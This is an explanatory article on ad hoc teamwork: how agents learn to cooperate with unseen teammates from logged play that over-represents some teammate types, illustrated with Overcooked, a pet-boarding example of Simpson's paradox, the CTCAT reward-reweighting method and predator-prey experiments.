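# Learning to cooperate with unseen teammates from logged data that over-represent some teammate types

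## Teamwork with strangers, and what recorded play leaves out

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate on a shared task with teammates it has never met, with no chance to agree on a plan beforehand. An agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions. Some agents learn this skill from records of past play, which avoids having to arrange new games with many different partners. But these records seldom contain every kind of teammate in the proportions the agent will later meet. They may include too many of one kind and none of another, or show each way of playing mostly alongside certain partners. An agent that learns from such records can wrongly attribute to its own choices results that its teammate caused.

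### Two cooks, one of them new

Two cooks share a small kitchen and cannot talk to each other. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook, plate the soup and carry it to the serving counter. They try to serve as many soups as they can before time runs out. The first cook always handles the onions and does not intend to change. The second cook is new and would do best to handle the plates. If the first cook always handled the plates instead, the newcomer should handle the onions, because otherwise nobody would fill the pot.

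In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) simplified the video game Overcooked into this kitchen to test cooperation. In their version, each soup cooks for 20 time steps and earns every player 20 points when delivered. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

The newcomer is the *ego agent*, the one member of the team that researchers train and control. Everyone else is a *teammate*. The ego agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action given what it has seen so far, and the *return* is the total reward of an episode, which in the kitchen means one timed game. Write $J(\pi, m)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ earns on average with teammate $m$. A *best response* to $m$ is a policy that makes this average as high as possible:

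$$\mathrm{BR}(m) \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, m)$$

The sign is "∈" and not "=" because several policies may tie. A best response to the onion cook is an efficient way of handling the plates. Computing a best response exactly is usually infeasible in large games. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, approximates it by training an agent with only one fixed teammate.

A low return does not by itself show whether the ego agent played badly or the teammate was so weak that no partner could have done much better. *JaxAHT* therefore divides the return by an estimate of what a best response would have earned with the same teammate. Making that estimate requires extra games with the teammate, which someone who has only recorded play cannot run.

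### From pick-up soccer to a research field

Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, criticized existing methods for assuming that the whole team was developed together. They placed a single agent in an unknown team of robot soccer players and proposed two techniques for fitting in, one adaptive and one predictive.

Five years later, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) formally defined the problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* and posed it to the field as a challenge. The paper opens with an accident in a foreign park. A cyclist falls and strangers rush over, but nobody knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who speaks which language. They share a goal but have had no chance to plan. The paper's machine counterpart is a set of rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world. Stone and colleagues insisted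 that the task is to build one good agent rather than a good team. The designer has to accept the teammates as they are, perhaps because they are old systems that nobody can alter any more.

They also proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents. It takes a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, replaces a random member with one candidate, and records the team's score. It does the same with the other candidate, repeats this over many tasks and teams, and compares the candidates' total scores. The result depends on which teammates are in the pool and how often each is drawn. *JaxAHT* follows the common practice of weighting every test teammate equally, which is reasonable but isn't based on measuring which teammates the agent will meet.

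In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) counted 464 papers that used the phrase "ad hoc teamwork". By then the field also had a workshop series and a "drop-in" challenge at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition. The survey reduces the problem to three assumptions. First, there is no prior coordination, so the team cannot train together or assign roles in advance. Second, the ego agent does not control its teammates' policies, though its actions may influence what they do. Third, everyone shares a common objective, even if some also have individual interests.

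The problem is hard because agents are not allowed to train together. Agents that learn together tend to settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints. Agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, a convention that no human partner would immediately understand.

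Some of the literature uses the name *zero-shot coordination* for a closely related problem, though authors distinguish the two differently. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case in which all agents always receive identical rewards. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) instead define it by the partner's origin, which must be the same training algorithm in zero-shot coordination but need not be in ad hoc play. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the idea to language models, with a benchmark in which agents must adapt to one another through ordinary language without an agreed protocol.

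### Types and instances

An ego agent could in principle learn a separate best response for every teammate, but most teammates turn up only occasionally in practice. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* that learning a response for each individual then takes too many resources. It also would not help with strangers, whom the agent has had no chance to study.

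So researchers group teammates into types. A *teammate instance* is one teammate with its own fixed way of behaving. A *teammate type* is a group of instances that the ego agent treats alike, on the assumption that the same response suits them all. For example, the *JaxAHT* kitchen has a programmed onion specialist with an adjustable probability of leaving onions on the counter instead of taking them to the pot. Each setting of that probability gives a different instance, and it is natural to group them all under the type "onion specialist".

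Stone and colleagues compared the finished agent to someone with a toolbox in which each tool suits one class of teammates. The agent also needs a way to tell which class it is facing, and many systems do this by Bayesian inference from the teammate's behaviour. Experts write some teammate types by hand. Other researchers learn them from data, and one project that Mirsky and colleagues describe used a large number of students' solutions to an assignment. Others use a learning algorithm to generate a varied population of teammates.

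All of this assumes that teammates of the same type share a best response, which is a weaker assumption than it may look. Two instances of a type can call for the same response and still bring quite different returns. For example, a quick onion cook and a slow one may both need a partner who stays on the plates, so they belong to one type, but the quick cook's team will serve more soup whatever the partner does. A learner that uses only the type will not detect that difference.

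### Where the records come from

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward, usually by acting, seeing what happens and trying something else. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the variant that matters here, in which the algorithm learns only from previously collected data, called *offline data*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples. A company that builds self-driving cars cannot send out a possibly unsafe controller just to see what it does, so it has to learn from logs of human driving. A recommendation service cannot keep showing people bad suggestions to gather information, so it learns from old clicks.

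In ad hoc teamwork, researchers sometimes generate the logged data themselves. *PADiff* (2025) describes the usual procedure. At the start of each episode, researchers draw some teammates from a varied pool and have them play with the ego agent. They store the full trajectory of each game and train the ego policy on the collected data. Because they choose how to draw the teammates, they partly control the *teammate mix*, which is the share of each teammate instance or type in the data.

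More often the imbalance is an unplanned by-product. An agent in training does not try every policy equally often with every teammate, because it adjusts its play to its current partner and may follow an exploration rule that favours whatever seems new. Xing and colleagues list curiosity-driven exploration among the reasons why teammates end up unevenly spread across ego policies. They also list *replay buffers*, the stores of past interactions from which many agents learn. If the available partners changed while a buffer was filling up, its data pairs the agent's early, clumsy policies with the early partners and its later policies with the later ones.

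Records of human play include only the people who were recruited and whose games were kept after filtering. Carroll and colleagues gathered their kitchen games through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and removed games that scored below roughly what one person could score alone. The *JaxAHT* developers paid 180 people to play a food-gathering game with bots. They dropped any player with more than 35% failed actions, more than 15% idle ones, or a score of zero in at least five of eight games, which cut 1,440 games to 1,299. These filters are a reasonable way to remove people who were not trying, but they may also remove some who were confused or hesitant, and an agent in real use will meet such people.

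Hobby communities supply far more games, but their data are biased too. Dizdarević and colleagues collected more than 100,000 two-player Hanabi games from the website hanab.live, all of which follow the conventions of one group of enthusiasts. They argue that players mix those conventions freely enough to give the data a variety of styles. That is a fair claim about the group, but the data include no players who never learned the conventions. Some players also play repeatedly with the same partner. The human sample in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026), from the same website, has 425 games by 155 players but only 95 distinct pairs. Regular partners are no longer strangers, so their games are a slightly imperfect guide to how strangers work together.

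### Three faults that look alike

"Some types are over-represented" can describe three different faults in a dataset.

One is *confounding*, in which the teammate mix differs between the ego policies under comparison. Suppose that staying on the plates is the better policy with both the quick and the slow onion cook, but that in the log the ego agent mostly stayed on the plates with the slow cook and mostly helped with the onions with the quick one. Helping with the onions then looks better because it was mostly recorded with the quick cook, who produces more soup. A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates a misleading link between them. Here it is the identity of the cook. Xing and colleagues call the problem *type confounding* when it arises among the instances of a single type, and their theory implies that more data of the same kind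 will not fix it.

Suppose instead that every policy met the same cooks in the same proportions, nine onion cooks to one plate cook, but the agent then works in a kitchen where most cooks are plate cooks. The log allows a fair comparison of the policies, but only for its own mix of partners, which differs from the mix the agent will meet. This difference is called *distribution shift*. It would hardly affect an agent that recognised every partner at once and had learned a good response to each, but an agent that must act before it knows its partner will lean towards whatever suited the majority in its data.

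The term has a wider meaning in offline reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for any mismatch between the situations in the record and those that the target policy would bring about, which can arise even when the teammates stay the same. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates gaps in the data from conditions that change after data collection ends. A new teammate mix is a change in conditions because, to the ego agent, a teammate's habits are part of how the kitchen responds to its actions. Carroll and colleagues treated teammates this way when they trained agents with a model of the human player built into the environment.

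*Lack of coverage* means that some teammate types are missing altogether. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) gives the example of an agent trained only with teammates who walk to landmark A. The agent will also go to A, so it will do badly with teammates who walk to B. Training with many partners doesn't prevent this if they differ only in the path they take to A.

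Theorists of offline learning measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*, which grows as the data under-represent the situations that the best policy would visit. When it is infinite, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* treats improvement as impossible without further assumptions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* adds that the data need not cover everything, because the learner needs only one near-optimal policy, not an accurate evaluation of every policy. This helps less in ad hoc teamwork, where that one policy must contain a good response to each teammate type it may meet, and the data must include information about each of those responses.

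Confounding, distribution shift and lack of coverage need different repairs. *Reweighting* means counting some recorded interactions more and others less, so that the data imitate a different teammate mix. It can reduce confounding if the data identify the teammates and include some games of each policy with each of them. It can correct for distribution shift if someone knows what mix to expect. It cannot fix lack of coverage, because a missing teammate type has no games to count more heavily. The following sections therefore sort cases by fault, though a single dataset can easily have more than one.

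## How the wrong policy can look best for a whole type

Confounding can lead an agent to choose the policy that works worse with every kind of teammate in its data. Xing and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who runs a pet-boarding shop. Most of the pets are new to her, so boarding them is a case of ad hoc teamwork, with Alice as the ego agent and the pet as her teammate. She assumes that some pets want more company in a strange place while others prefer to be alone, so she prepares two policies. With cats, policy 1 pleases 600 of 1,000 customers and policy 2 pleases 500 of 1,000. Alice concludes that policy 1 is the best response to the type "cat".

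One day she splits the cats by age and finds that Policy 2 is better for both kittens and adult cats. The subgroup figures below are illustrative, but they add up to Alice's totals.

| | Adult cats | Kittens | All cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Policy 2 | 320 of 400 (80%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Policy 2 is ten percentage points better in each age group but ten points worse overall. Adult cats are much easier to look after, and under either policy their owners are 50 points more likely to be pleased than the owners of kittens. Alice used policy 1 mostly with adults and policy 2 mostly with kittens, and this difference in age mix makes policy 1 look better overall.

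This example treats each of the two age groups as one teammate instance, as if all kittens behaved alike and all adult cats did too. This simplification matters for correcting the error.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*, after Simpson's 1951 paper, though Pearson and Yule had described it about half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data, in which a larger share of patients died in Italy than in China overall, but a larger share died in China within every age group.

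### When the ranking reverses

A reversal requires the subgroup to be related both to the outcome and to the choice of policy. In Alice's shop the arithmetic is simple. Policy 1's apparent lead, in percentage points, is

$$-10 + 50 \times (a_1 - a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of adults among the cats that policy 1 and policy 2 met. The −10 is the real difference between the policies. The rest comes from the difference in clientele. With shares of 0.8 and 0.4, it adds 20 points and turns a real deficit of 10 into an apparent lead of 10.

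Over-representation alone therefore does not reverse this ranking. If 80% of the cats were adults under both policies, policy 1 would please 60% of customers and policy 2 would please 70%, so Alice would choose correctly, however few kittens she had seen. The ranking reverses only if policy 1's share of adults exceeds policy 2's by more than 20 points. But even a 10-point gap would halve policy 2's apparent lead, and a cautious analyst might then dismiss that lead as noise.

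A reversal also requires the two policies' ranges of success rates to overlap. If policy 2 did better with kittens than policy 1 did with adults, no mixture of customers could put policy 1 ahead. So reversals are a danger mainly where the teammate affects success more than the policy does. This is common in team games, because a weak partner can spoil almost any plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which full reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That low rate is less reassuring for ad hoc teamwork than for an arbitrary table, because agents deliberately fit their play to their partners, which creates the link between policy and teammate that a reversal needs.

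### Setting a policy instead of observing it

Xing and colleagues analyse the error with a dependency graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its elements are the teammate instance, the instance's type, the ego agent's policy and the outcome. During training, an arrow runs from the instance to the policy, because the agent adjusts its policy as it interacts with that teammate. The instance and the policy together produce the outcome, so an arrow runs from each of them to it. An arrow also runs from the instance to the type, because an instance's behaviour determines its type.

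Two routes in this graph connect the policy with the outcome. The direct arrow is the effect that Alice wants to measure. The other route goes backwards from the policy to the instance and then forwards to the outcome:

$$\text{policy} \leftarrow \text{instance} \rightarrow \text{outcome}$$

This is called a *back-door path* because it starts with an arrow pointing into the policy. It creates an association between policy and outcome even if the policy has no effect. Most stays under policy 1 are by adult cats, and most adult cats' stays go well. A learner given only "cat, policy 1, pleased" cannot separate this association from the policy's own effect.

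The *do-operator*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, makes the distinction precise. Let $\pi$ be a policy, $\theta$ a type and $y^*$ the best attainable outcome, here a pleased customer. Then $p(y^* \mid \pi, \theta)$ is the success rate among the stays in which Alice happened to use $\pi$ with that type, and $p(y^* \mid do(\pi), \theta)$ is the success rate she would get with that type if someone made her use $\pi$ whatever cat came in. In the graph, $do(\pi)$ deletes every arrow that points into the policy and keeps the others. Alice could do the same in her shop by tossing a coin to choose the policy for each new cat.

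The mistake happens during training, before the agent has to recognise any teammate's type. If the agent stores the wrong response for a type, it will retrieve the wrong policy at deployment even when it recognises that type correctly.

### From the raw average to the corrected one

The aim is to work out $p(y^* \mid do(\pi), \theta)$ from records in which nobody tossed a coin. Write $m$ for a teammate instance. The overall success rate is an average over instances:

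$$p(y^* \mid do(\pi), \theta) = \sum_m p(y^* \mid do(\pi), \theta, m)\; p(m \mid do(\pi), \theta)$$

Both factors on the right contain a $do$, so neither can be computed from the records yet. Xing and colleagues remove the two operators one at a time.

The factor $p(y^* \mid do(\pi), \theta, m)$ is the success rate with one particular instance $m$. If Alice looks only at kittens, the instance no longer varies, so it cannot produce a misleading association. This closes the back-door path, and the success rate is the same whether she observes the policy or sets it. The type $\theta$ also drops out, because a guest known to be a kitten is already known to be a cat. This leaves $p(y^* \mid \pi, m)$, which Alice can read from her table.

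The factor $p(m \mid do(\pi), \theta)$ is instance $m$'s share of type $\theta$ when someone sets the policy. Choosing the policy by coin toss does not affect which cat comes through the door, so the factor equals $p(m \mid \theta)$, the instance's share of the type as a whole. In the graph, deleting the arrow into the policy leaves only one path between policy and instance, which runs through their common effect, the outcome. That path creates no association between them unless someone selects cases by outcome.

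Putting the two results together gives the ideal average:

$$p(y^* \mid do(\pi), \theta) = \sum_m p(y^* \mid \pi, m)\; p(m \mid \theta)$$

Alice's log contains 1,200 adults and 800 kittens, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Policy 1 scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.5. Policy 2 scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6.

An agent that learns from all the cats together computes something else:

$$p(y^* \mid \pi, \theta) = \sum_m p(y^* \mid \pi, m)\; p(m \mid \pi, \theta)$$

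The success rates are the same as before, but the shares differ because $p(m \mid \pi, \theta)$ is the mix of instances that this policy was paired with. That mix was 80% adults for policy 1 and 40% for policy 2, which gives the misleading 0.6 and 0.5 again.

The remaining step turns the raw average into the ideal one by multiplying each term by a weight:

$$w = \frac{p(m \mid \theta)}{p(m \mid \pi, \theta)}$$

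Bayes' rule gives another way to write the denominator:

$$p(m \mid \pi, \theta) = \frac{p(m \mid \theta)\; p(\pi \mid \theta, m)}{p(\pi \mid \theta)}$$

When this replaces the denominator, $p(m \mid \theta)$ cancels:

$$w = \frac{p(\pi \mid \theta)}{p(\pi \mid \theta, m)}$$

Each record's weight is how often the agent used the policy with the type as a whole, divided by how often it used the policy with this instance. Records of an over-used pairing get a weight below 1, and those of an under-used pairing get one above 1. Alice used each policy in half of all stays, so the numerator is always 0.5.

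| | Weight for adult cats | Weight for kittens | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.5 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75 | 0.5 ÷ 1/4 = 2 | 0.5 |
| Policy 2 | 0.5 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5 | 0.5 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3 | 0.6 |

After weighting, policy 1's 800 adults count as 600 and its 200 kittens as 400. Policy 2's 400 adults also count as 600, and its 600 kittens as 400. Both policies now have the same mix of adults and kittens, so the better one scores higher.

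The ideal average is an instance of Pearl's back-door formula, which was known before anyone applied it to teammates. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) state the same contrast for any hidden factor that affects both actions and rewards. The observed average uses the factor's distribution given the action, while the causal average uses its distribution without conditioning on the action. Xing and colleagues add that grouping teammates into types can create this problem within each type.

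They also describe $p(m \mid \theta)$ as inaccessible, which seems too strong for a log that identifies every instance. Alice can count 1,200 adults among 2,000 cats, and computing the rewritten weight requires the same counts. The weight's practical advantage is that it applies to a single record, so a learning algorithm can use it as each record arrives, without keeping a separate success rate for every pairing of policy and instance.

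### Correcting the reward by counting

Their algorithm is called CTCAT, for "Controlling Type Confounding in Ad hoc Teamwork". The basic version builds on *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option brings and moves it a little towards each new result. For a given type, CTCAT repeats these steps until the estimates settle:

1. Take a record consisting of an instance, a policy and an outcome.
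2. Update two tallies: how often each policy has met the type, and how often it has met this instance.
3. Turn the tallies into the proportions $p(\pi \mid \theta)$ and $p(\pi \mid \theta, m)$.
4. Multiply the reward by the weight, $\hat r = r \cdot p(\pi \mid \theta) / p(\pi \mid \theta, m)$.
5. Use $\hat r$ in place of the original reward to update the running estimate.

If a pleased customer is worth 1, a pleased kitten owner under policy 1 comes to count as 2 and a pleased owner of an adult cat as 0.75. The average adjusted rewards approach 0.5 for policy 1 and 0.6 for policy 2. The correction changes only the reward, so it can be used with other learning methods. Xing and colleagues also use it with a neural network in the next section's experiments.

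### More cats, same mistake

Suppose Alice's business grew a hundredfold and her habits stayed the same. Policy 1 would please 60,000 of 100,000 customers and policy 2 would please 50,000 of 100,000. The usual 95% margin of error on policy 1's rate would shrink from about 3 percentage points to about 0.3, but the interval would still be centered on 60%, when the right figure is 50%. More records would reduce random error but not the error from confounding, which depends on the proportions in the log, and these would be the same as before.

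Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, measured this effect in a simulation of an engine that an operator can keep or replace. In each period the engine has a hidden grade. At low mileage, one grade raises the chance of wear from 30% to 70% and also makes the operator more likely to keep the engine. If the operator kept the engine regardless of its grade, the chance of wear would be 50%, but it is 60% in the periods when the operator chose to keep it. Rawat simulated 20 datasets of 2,000 runs each and used them to estimate the value of a fixed replacement rule, whose true value was 5.34. The uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.60 on average, with a standard error of 0.004. When the data included the grade, a back-door adjustment cut the average error to 0.01.

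If Alice chose policies by coin toss for a while, and the new customers brought the same 60:40 mix of adults and kittens, the new records would rank the policies correctly without any weights. She would lose much of this benefit if she added them to the old log. With 1,000 new customers per policy, the combined totals would tie at 1,100 pleased out of 2,000 for each policy.

More of the old data helps only once Alice has written down the cats' ages. The extra records then make the corrected rates more precise, especially for pairings she has rarely tried.

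### What the correction takes for granted

CTCAT needs a log that identifies the teammate. Xing and colleagues assume that the instance is the only confounder and that the agent has full access to it. Statisticians call this assumption *unconfoundedness*, and nobody can verify it from the log alone. If Alice also preferred policy 2 during noisy holiday weeks, when every pet is harder to please, recording ages would remove only part of the bias.

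The label must also describe what the teammate was like before the policy acted on it. Suppose the columns in Alice's table meant "calm by the end of the stay" and "agitated by the end of the stay" instead of "adult" and "kitten". If policy 1 made more cats calm, its larger share of calm cats would be part of its benefit, and weighting it away would be a mistake. The raw totals, 600 against 500, would then be the right comparison, provided nothing else confounded them. The numbers are identical under both readings, so no statistical test on them can show which reading is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with birth control pills, which affect the risk of blood clots partly by preventing pregnancy. An analyst who wants the pill's whole effect should not hold pregnancy fixed. This is a hazard in ad hoc teamwork because designers often sort teammates by their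 behaviour during play, and the ego agent may have provoked some of that behaviour.

Every policy must have been tried with every instance, a condition called *positivity*. Suppose policy 1 had been tried with no kittens and 1,000 adults, and had pleased the owners of 700 of them, while policy 2's records stayed the same. The log would then be 70% adults, and CTCAT would give policy 1 a score of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, counting the missing kittens as zero without any warning. Policy 1's true score could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.79, depending on how well it works with kittens, and policy 2's score of 0.65 is within that range. In a game where failure brings a negative reward, counting missing pairings as zero could make an untested policy look better than it is.

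Rare pairings cause a milder form of the same problem. If policy 1 had met only 5 of the 800 kittens, each of those records would have a weight of 80. If one more of those kittens' owners were pleased, policy 1's corrected rate would rise by 8 points, nearly as much as the difference between the policies.

Medical statisticians know this problem well because they use weights of the same form to correct for doctors' choices of treatment. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated patients over many visits, with some combinations of health and treatment very rare. Even minor shortages of these combinations made the estimates unstable and increased their bias. A common remedy is to cap extreme weights, for example at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but Spreafico found that aggressive capping made the bias worse.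 The problem is a little easier for the ego agent if it chooses one policy per episode, because its weights then don't multiply over time as the medical weights do from visit to visit.

Positivity is also hard to satisfy when most teammates appear only occasionally. Suppose each cat came only once and Alice treated each one as its own instance. Every cat would have met only one policy, so $p(\pi \mid \theta, m)$ would be 1 in every record and every weight would be 0.5. The adjusted averages would be 0.30 for policy 1 and 0.25 for policy 2, so the wrong policy would still look better. The correction works for Alice because she already knows that age is the trait to record. With real teammates, someone has to find groups that are large enough to have met every policy and whose members are similar enough to remove the confounding. The theory gives no procedure for finding these groups.

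Another assumption is that all instances of a type share a best response. When they do, a policy that is best with each instance is best for any mix of them, as long as the mix is the same for every policy compared. Pearl calls a version of this the *causal sure-thing principle*. When the assumption fails, the best policy can depend on the mix. Suppose policy 1 pleased 80% of adult-cat owners and 30% of kitten owners, while policy 2 pleased 70% and 50%. If 60% of the owners had adult cats, policy 2 would please more owners overall, 62% to 60%. If 80% had adult cats, policy 1 would please more, 70% to 66%.

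This matters because the correction restores the mix in the log, which may differ from the mix at deployment. CTCAT gives Alice's policies the rates they would have had if both had met 60% adults. With the original success rates, in a shop where only 20% of the cats are adults, policy 2 would please 40% of customers instead of the corrected 60%, though it would still be the right choice.

### When nobody recorded the teammate

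If Alice never wrote down the cats' ages, she cannot compute the weights. Confounded records do not determine a policy's exact value, so *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the tightest bounds that the data support. In this approach, called *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden factor could have influenced the choice of policy, then works out every result compatible with that limit.

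Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use a common version called the marginal sensitivity model. Its parameter $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which the hidden information could raise or lower the odds of choosing a policy, and $\Gamma = 1$ means no hidden confounding. Let $\tilde W$ be 1 divided by the observed probability of the policy, and let $W$ be the same quantity with the hidden information included. Then

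$$1 + \frac{\tilde W - 1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; W \;\le\; 1 + \Gamma(\tilde W - 1)$$

In Alice's shop $\tilde W$ is 2, because she used each policy half the time. Her odds of using policy 1 were even overall but only 1 to 3 with kittens, so a limit of $\Gamma = 3$ is just large enough to describe what she really did. Each record's weight then lies between 4/3 and 4. Policy 1 has its lowest possible success rate when its 600 pleased customers get the smallest weight and its 400 displeased customers get the largest, which gives 800 out of 2,400, or 33%. Swapping the weights gives the highest rate, 82%. The range for policy 2 is 25% to 75%. Both ranges contain the correct figures of 50% and 60%, but they overlap so much that Alice could not choose between the policies. The ranges begin to overlap once $\Gamma$ passes about 1.22, so even a slight hidden preference in her choices would put her original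 conclusion in doubt.

The answer depends heavily on $\Gamma$, which cannot be estimated from the confounded data. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bases the choice of $\Gamma$ on policymakers' prior beliefs about how strong the hidden influence could be, which can be checked against bounds from a more credible source. For a study of job training, the paper used bounds derived from random assignment of eligibility. Game developers could get a similar check by running a small batch of games with randomly chosen policies. When the range is too wide to support a decision, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting data that resolve the confounding.

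Indirect signs of a teammate's identity can sometimes narrow the possibilities. Rawat describes methods that use two kinds of *proxy*, meaning a recorded quantity that is a noisy sign of the hidden factor. One such method was tested in a simulated hospital where the doctor knew whether a patient had diabetes but the records often omitted it. The method ranked treatment policies correctly in 82% to 100% of tests in which uncorrected methods failed. A teammate's early moves might also serve as proxies, but only if they meet strict conditions about what influences them.

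Bounds are most useful when the hidden factor affects only one decision. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) gives the example of a doctor who uses unrecorded information to decide on antibiotics at admission, after which the staff follow standard protocols. In the paper's simulated medical cases, the bounds for one affected decision remained informative under substantial confounding. When a hidden factor can affect every decision, the possible bias grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Alice makes one choice per stay, so bounds are more likely to be useful in her case. When an ego agent adapts to an unrecorded partner at every move of a long game, the bounds on its policy's value may be too wide to use.

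## Agents trained on deliberately skewed teammate samples

Alice had only a table of totals. A trained agent also watches its partner, and might learn enough from the partner's behaviour to avoid her mistake. To test this, Xing and colleagues built a game whose best policy they knew, skewed the recorded games against that policy, and checked which policy several agents chose.

### A hunt for two predators

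The game is a version of predator-prey, a common test in ad hoc teamwork. Four prey are on a 20×20 grid, where an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Each prey moves at random inside its own 4×4 enclosure and stands still when a predator is next to it. Two predators, one of them the ego agent, catch a prey by surrounding it together. Each predator sees only its own position, its teammate's position and the nearest prey.

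Each predator also has a private list of the prey it wants. It earns +1 for catching a listed prey with its teammate, and −1 if the game ends without such a catch, which happens after at most 300 steps. The lists let Xing and colleagues set a predator's behaviour directly. They trained predators on every combination of the four prey, then chose three lists for the teammates and four for the ego agent's candidate policies. In this experiment, the ego agent learns only which of those four ready-made policies to use.

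Two of the teammates appear in the training records and the third is unseen. All three want prey 1, which only policy 1 hunts. Xing and colleagues measured how often each pairing succeeded:

| | Policy 1 (prey 1, 2, 3) | Policy 2 (prey 2, 3) | Policy 3 (prey 2) | Policy 4 (prey 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard teammate (prey 1, 4) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Easy teammate (prey 1, 2, 3) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
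| Unseen teammate (prey 1, 2, 4) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

Policy 1 is the best response to all three teammates, so they belong to one type. But any policy looks good with the easy teammate. Even policy 4 succeeds more often with the easy teammate than policy 1 does with the hard one, which makes a reversal possible.

### Skewing the pairings

Xing and colleagues built the training records by drawing a known teammate 10,000 times, having it play with one of the candidate policies, and storing the interactions in a replay buffer. They did this under four sampling conditions. In the even condition, each of the eight policy-teammate pairings made up an eighth of the records. The other three conditions each favoured one inferior policy. To favour policy 2, for example, they paired policy 1 with the hard teammate in about 90% of its games and policy 2 with the easy teammate in about 90% of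 its games. Policies 3 and 4 played equally often with each teammate.

A learner that ignored its partner's identity would then give policy 2 a success rate of 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.80. It would give policy 1 only 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.46. The same arithmetic gives the apparent success rates in all four conditions:

| Sampling condition | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
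| Even | **0.68** | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Favours policy 2 | 0.46 | **0.80** | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Favours policy 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | **0.68** | 0.29 |
| Favours policy 4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.38 | **0.51** |

In every condition, each known teammate still appears in half of the records and each policy in a quarter, so checking only how often each teammate appears would not reveal a problem. Because this mix never changes, the experiment is a clean test of confounding.

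Xing and colleagues tested only an even split and one of about 90:10, but a smaller skew could also mislead a learner that relies on averages. Policy 2 would overtake policy 1 at a split of roughly 65:35, policy 3 at about 73:27, and policy 4 at about 85:15.

A 90:10 split is easy to correct because each rare pairing still has about 250 records, enough that no estimate depends on a handful of games. CTCAT gives each common pairing a weight of about 0.56 and each rare one a weight of about 5, which brings policies 1 and 2 back to 0.68 and 0.47.

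### What the agents chose

Xing and colleagues compared CTCAT with four published methods (FIAM, LIAM, MeLIBA and ODITS), which all infer something about the teammate from observations and use it to choose actions. They also included a version of CTCAT without the reward correction. Every agent first stood still and watched its teammate for a fixed number of steps, picking a candidate policy at each step. It then played the policy it had picked most often.

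The choices of all four published methods, and of uncorrected CTCAT, changed with the policy the sampling favoured. Corrected CTCAT chose consistently in all four conditions. Only the pairings in the records differed between conditions, so they must have caused the changes. Watching the teammate did not protect the standard agents from the confounding.

How much a wrong choice lowers the success rate depends on the partner. With the unseen teammate, using policy 3 instead of policy 1 lowers it by 9 percentage points, from 0.73 to 0.64. Using policy 2 lowers it by 34 points, and policy 4 by 72. Yet in the records skewed towards policy 4, that policy leads policy 1 by only about 6 points, the smallest of the three false leads. A developer therefore can't assume that wrongly choosing a policy with a narrow lead in the log will lower the success rate only slightly.

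### Watching the teammate for longer

Xing and colleagues then tried watching times of 5, 10 and 15 steps, using the records that favoured policy 2. A well-trained pair finishes the game in 15.86 steps on average, so the longest watching time was nearly a whole game.

Most of the comparison agents chose policy 1 about 10 percentage points more often when they watched for longer. They still chose it only about 30% to 50% of the time, while CTCAT chose it more than 90% of the time, and a gap of about 40 points remained even when they watched longest.

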